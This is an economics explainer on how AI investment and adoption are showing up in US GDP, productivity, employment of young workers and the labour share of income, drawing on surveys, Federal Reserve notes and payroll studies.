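GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

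Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million. Statisticians subtract the $75 million because the investment figure includes it even though the equipment was produced in other countries, so the imports themselves do not reduce GDP.

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which is more than companies spent on the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Some of that spending would have happened without AI, so he counts only the part above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which is 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that three-quarters of that is imported, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. When he ran the build-out through the Federal Reserve's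 main model of the economy, GDP also came out about 0.3% higher.

That is the total effect since mid-2024, so it adds 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth in a typical year. Carollo and colleagues think only about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, according to a summary on the Chinese news site JRJ (2026). If so, subtracting imports from Furman's 1.3% would leave about 0.65% of GDP, still far less than one would expect from the headline spending.

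The stock market seems to have mattered about as much as the building work. People whose shares have risen tend to spend more, and including this effect doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP. If the building boom and the share gains both disappeared, he would expect growth to be about half a percentage point lower the following year. He stresses that this is only one model.

The economy was already close to full employment when the data-centre boom began, so some of that spending probably replaced other investment. An electrician wiring a data centre can't also wire a block of flats. Private investment in everything except data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that lower investment in housing was offsetting the boom for now. AI didn't cause all of these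 falls, but they are a reason not to count every dollar of data-centre spending as extra output.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent 2.5% of GDP on data centres every year, GDP would stay higher, but the spending would no longer add to growth. Investment will probably keep rising for a while, since JRJ reports that companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. But some gas turbines, which many data centres need for power, now take more than five years to arrive instead of two.

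All of these estimates are rough because the national accounts have no separate category for AI. Technology companies' capital spending also includes a lot besides AI, according to the Federal Reserve's July note. Amazon spends the most, but at the end of 2025 servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries.

The boom has also raised prices for people who never use AI. A group of consumer goods that includes computers, cameras and televisions had been getting about 3% cheaper every year. In the year to March 2026 it became nearly 8% more expensive, according to JRJ, partly because data centres were buying so many memory chips. Carollo and colleagues say that price rises like these have been large enough to raise overall inflation. If AI were already making goods and services much cheaper to produce, it should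 be pushing prices down, but that effect is not yet visible in the figures.

### Has productivity picked up?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December it raised the estimate to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), with output up 2.6% and hours worked up 0.2%.

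Output per hour grew by 2.4% over the past year, which is good by recent standards. It grew by 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and has grown by 2.3% a year since. The timing makes it hard to credit AI for this improvement. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of it began before generative AI had spread. If AI had added a lot since then, growth over the past year should be clearly higher than the average since 2019, but the two are almost the same.

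Growth looks much stronger in the third quarter alone, when output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest for six years. But the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points was larger than most forecasts of AI's yearly effect. Firms also tend to meet a sudden rise in demand with the staff they already have, which raises output per hour for a while with or without AI.

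Another series in the same release also looks like a boom, with output per hour at nonfinancial corporations up 5.0% over the year. But these companies produce roughly two-thirds of nonfarm business output, so productivity at the rest, such as banks, partnerships and small firms, would have to have fallen by nearly 3% to bring the nonfarm average down to 2.4%, which is hard to believe. The two series may differ mainly because they measure output in different ways. The bureau calculates these corporations' output from their costs and incomes, and their profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% in the same period.

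Comparing industries should be more informative than looking at the national average, because AI ought to help some industries much more than others. The Federal Reserve note sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown fastest in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But that group was already ahead, and the gaps between the groups have stayed fairly steady. A gap that widened over several years would be better evidence of an effect from AI, although these industries could also pull ahead for other reasons.

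The figures could be missing some of AI's effect. Firms' investment in reorganisation that the figures don't count would hold measured productivity down for now, as in the productivity J-curve. Statisticians also often calculate the output of services by adjusting revenue for price changes. If a law firm uses AI to write the same number of contracts at half the fee, and the price index misses the cut, the firm will seem to be producing half as much.

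Economists who have looked at the same data disagree a little. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly and that the signs are there "if you squint", but he calls them debatable. Growth of 2.4% is compatible with his view, and also with AI having had no effect. It is much harder to reconcile with AI having already added two or three percentage points a year, unless something else sharply reduced growth at the same time.

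### What do executives report?

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked the same questions in every country and worked with central banks, which helped persuade executives to answer.

They found that 69% of firms were using AI, most often to generate text. Over two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but their average use was only an hour and a half a week. More than 90% said AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same about productivity.

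Adoption rates still vary widely between surveys. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. A high adoption rate is weak evidence of economic effects, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one person there uses a chatbot to draft emails.

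The executives in the four-country survey expected much more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Those job losses would come to about 1.75 million across the four countries. (American employees who answered the same question expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5%.)

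A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. American executives expected a larger gain of 2.25%, or about three-quarters of a point a year. That would be a noticeable improvement, and it is roughly what economists expect too, but it is far below explosive growth.

Executives know their own firms' plans better than any outside forecaster, but they may not know what AI will be able to do in 2028, and they answered the survey before most of the advances of 2026. The survey also measures productivity as sales per employee, which a firm can raise by taking customers from a competitor. If every firm expects to do that, the average forecast will be too high for the economy as a whole.

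This may also be a problem in practice. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI's gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand for firms' products, rather than from cutting costs. They also found that measured productivity had risen less than executives thought.

### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each by age group.

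From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9%. A struggling company may stop hiring young people for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers also compared workers within the same firm. After this adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed.

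Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard began studying Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. So they knew which workers used AI and which employers encouraged it, whereas the Stanford researchers knew only what AI could do in each occupation. They found almost no average effect on pay or hours. Young Danes in exposed occupations did fare worse, much as young Americans had, but the decline was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI.

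The Danish result is a serious problem for the simplest explanation of the American one, which is that firms were replacing junior staff with AI. If they were, the firms that used AI should have cut back most. The pattern could instead come from something that affected the same occupations everywhere at about the same time, such as the end of the technology companies' pandemic hiring boom. The comparison within firms doesn't rule this out, because firms outside technology, such as banks, may also have decided that they hired too many programmers in 2021.

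But AI could still be responsible even without a link to adoption. An employer might put off hiring graduates because it expects to need fewer of them in two years, or an agency might lose work because its clients can now do it themselves. Denmark is also a small country whose labour market differs from others, and the early surveys took place when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

The American finding has held up in newer data. According to JRJ, the Federal Reserve paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25, which appears to come from a later version of the Stanford study, and says other research has reached similar conclusions. The fall seems to come from less hiring rather than layoffs. In a New York Fed survey, firms were more likely to report retraining staff whose jobs AI might affect than laying them off. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI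 is having some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. That seems fair, though the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

### Flat totals can hide a lot

A 16% fall for one group can be invisible in the national total. Suppose an economy has 1,000 jobs:

| Group | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed occupations | 50 | 42 |
| Older, exposed occupations | 250 | 254 |
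| Aged 22–25, other occupations | 100 | 102 |
| Older, other occupations | 600 | 602 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The youngest workers in exposed occupations have lost 16% of their jobs, but those losses are only 0.8% of total employment, and small gains elsewhere make up for them. The unemployment rate might not change either, because some of the young people who would have become programmers may now be working in shops.

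Total employment in the United States has been almost flat. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and the government lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Someone who expects AI to replace workers might see this as the start of that process.

But the labour force has also shrunk, by a million over the past year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. He quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Job creation and labour-force growth were both already near zero throughout 2025, according to Barr's February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026).

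Unemployment is 4.0% and isn't rising, which is good evidence against mass unemployment from AI. It doesn't rule out smaller losses, because people who lose their jobs and stop looking for work leave the labour force and aren't counted as unemployed. It would help to know why the labour force is shrinking, since retirement and lower immigration would shrink it even if AI had no effect.

AI is also creating some jobs. Manufacturers added 13,000 workers in November, with help from AI investment, and construction firms added 8,000. In the national total, new jobs building data centres offset junior programming jobs that nobody filled.

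### Workers' shrinking share

Employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production, and in theory it equals GDP. The year 2026 is on course to be the first on record in which employees get less than half of it.

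The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a different measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses and includes the work of the self-employed. It was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Many models of automation predict a falling labor share, but this fall began long before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the second measure was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from automation, from workers' weaker bargaining power and from changes in how business owners record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic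 Output*, 2026).

AI may well have contributed to the latest drop in workers' share of income, but perhaps without replacing many workers. A company that sells chips or computing power to the rest of the industry can make huge profits with few employees, and those profits lower that share even if every customer keeps all its staff. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, profits throughout the economy rose by $590 billion at an annual rate, nearly 2% of GDP.

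*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Pinheiro, 2026) offers some evidence that AI is not replacing workers on a large scale. In a model of the economy fitted to American data, AI appeared to complement highly skilled workers and their equipment rather than substitute for them, and its weight in production was still small. But a model of the whole economy can easily miss what happens to a group as small as young programmers.

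A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay either. After inflation, hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. More recent figures look worse for workers. In November, hourly wages were 3% higher than a year earlier, but prices had risen by about 3.7%.

### Why large gains on tasks add up to so little

Experiments regularly find that AI makes people much faster at particular tasks. Bottlenecks such as code review keep some of these gains out of the national figures. The Federal Reserve note adds that the experiments mostly cover jobs that suit AI, so they provide little evidence about work on building sites or in hotels.

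Light use is another reason. As a rough calculation, suppose 41% of workers each use AI for an hour and a half a week, as the executives did, on tasks that used to take three hours. They now do those tasks twice as fast, which would be a very large gain in an experiment, but each user saves only an hour and a half of a 40-hour week, or 3.75%. Across the whole workforce, the saving is about 1.5%.

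People will spend some of the saved time on longer breaks or on checking what the AI wrote. If they use half the saved time to produce more, output per hour rises by about 0.8%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, about the same as the bureau's revision from 2.1% to 2.4%. A better AI used for the same tasks would at most double the gain, even if it did them instantly.

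Wider and heavier use would make a much bigger difference. If 60% of workers used AI for tasks that took up half their week, and finished those tasks twice as fast, the same calculation would give a gain of about 7.5%. Spread over three years, that would add 2.5 points a year, which would double the current growth of output per hour and be very hard to miss. Hours of use may become a poor guide as agents spread, because an agent can work all night while nobody is using it.
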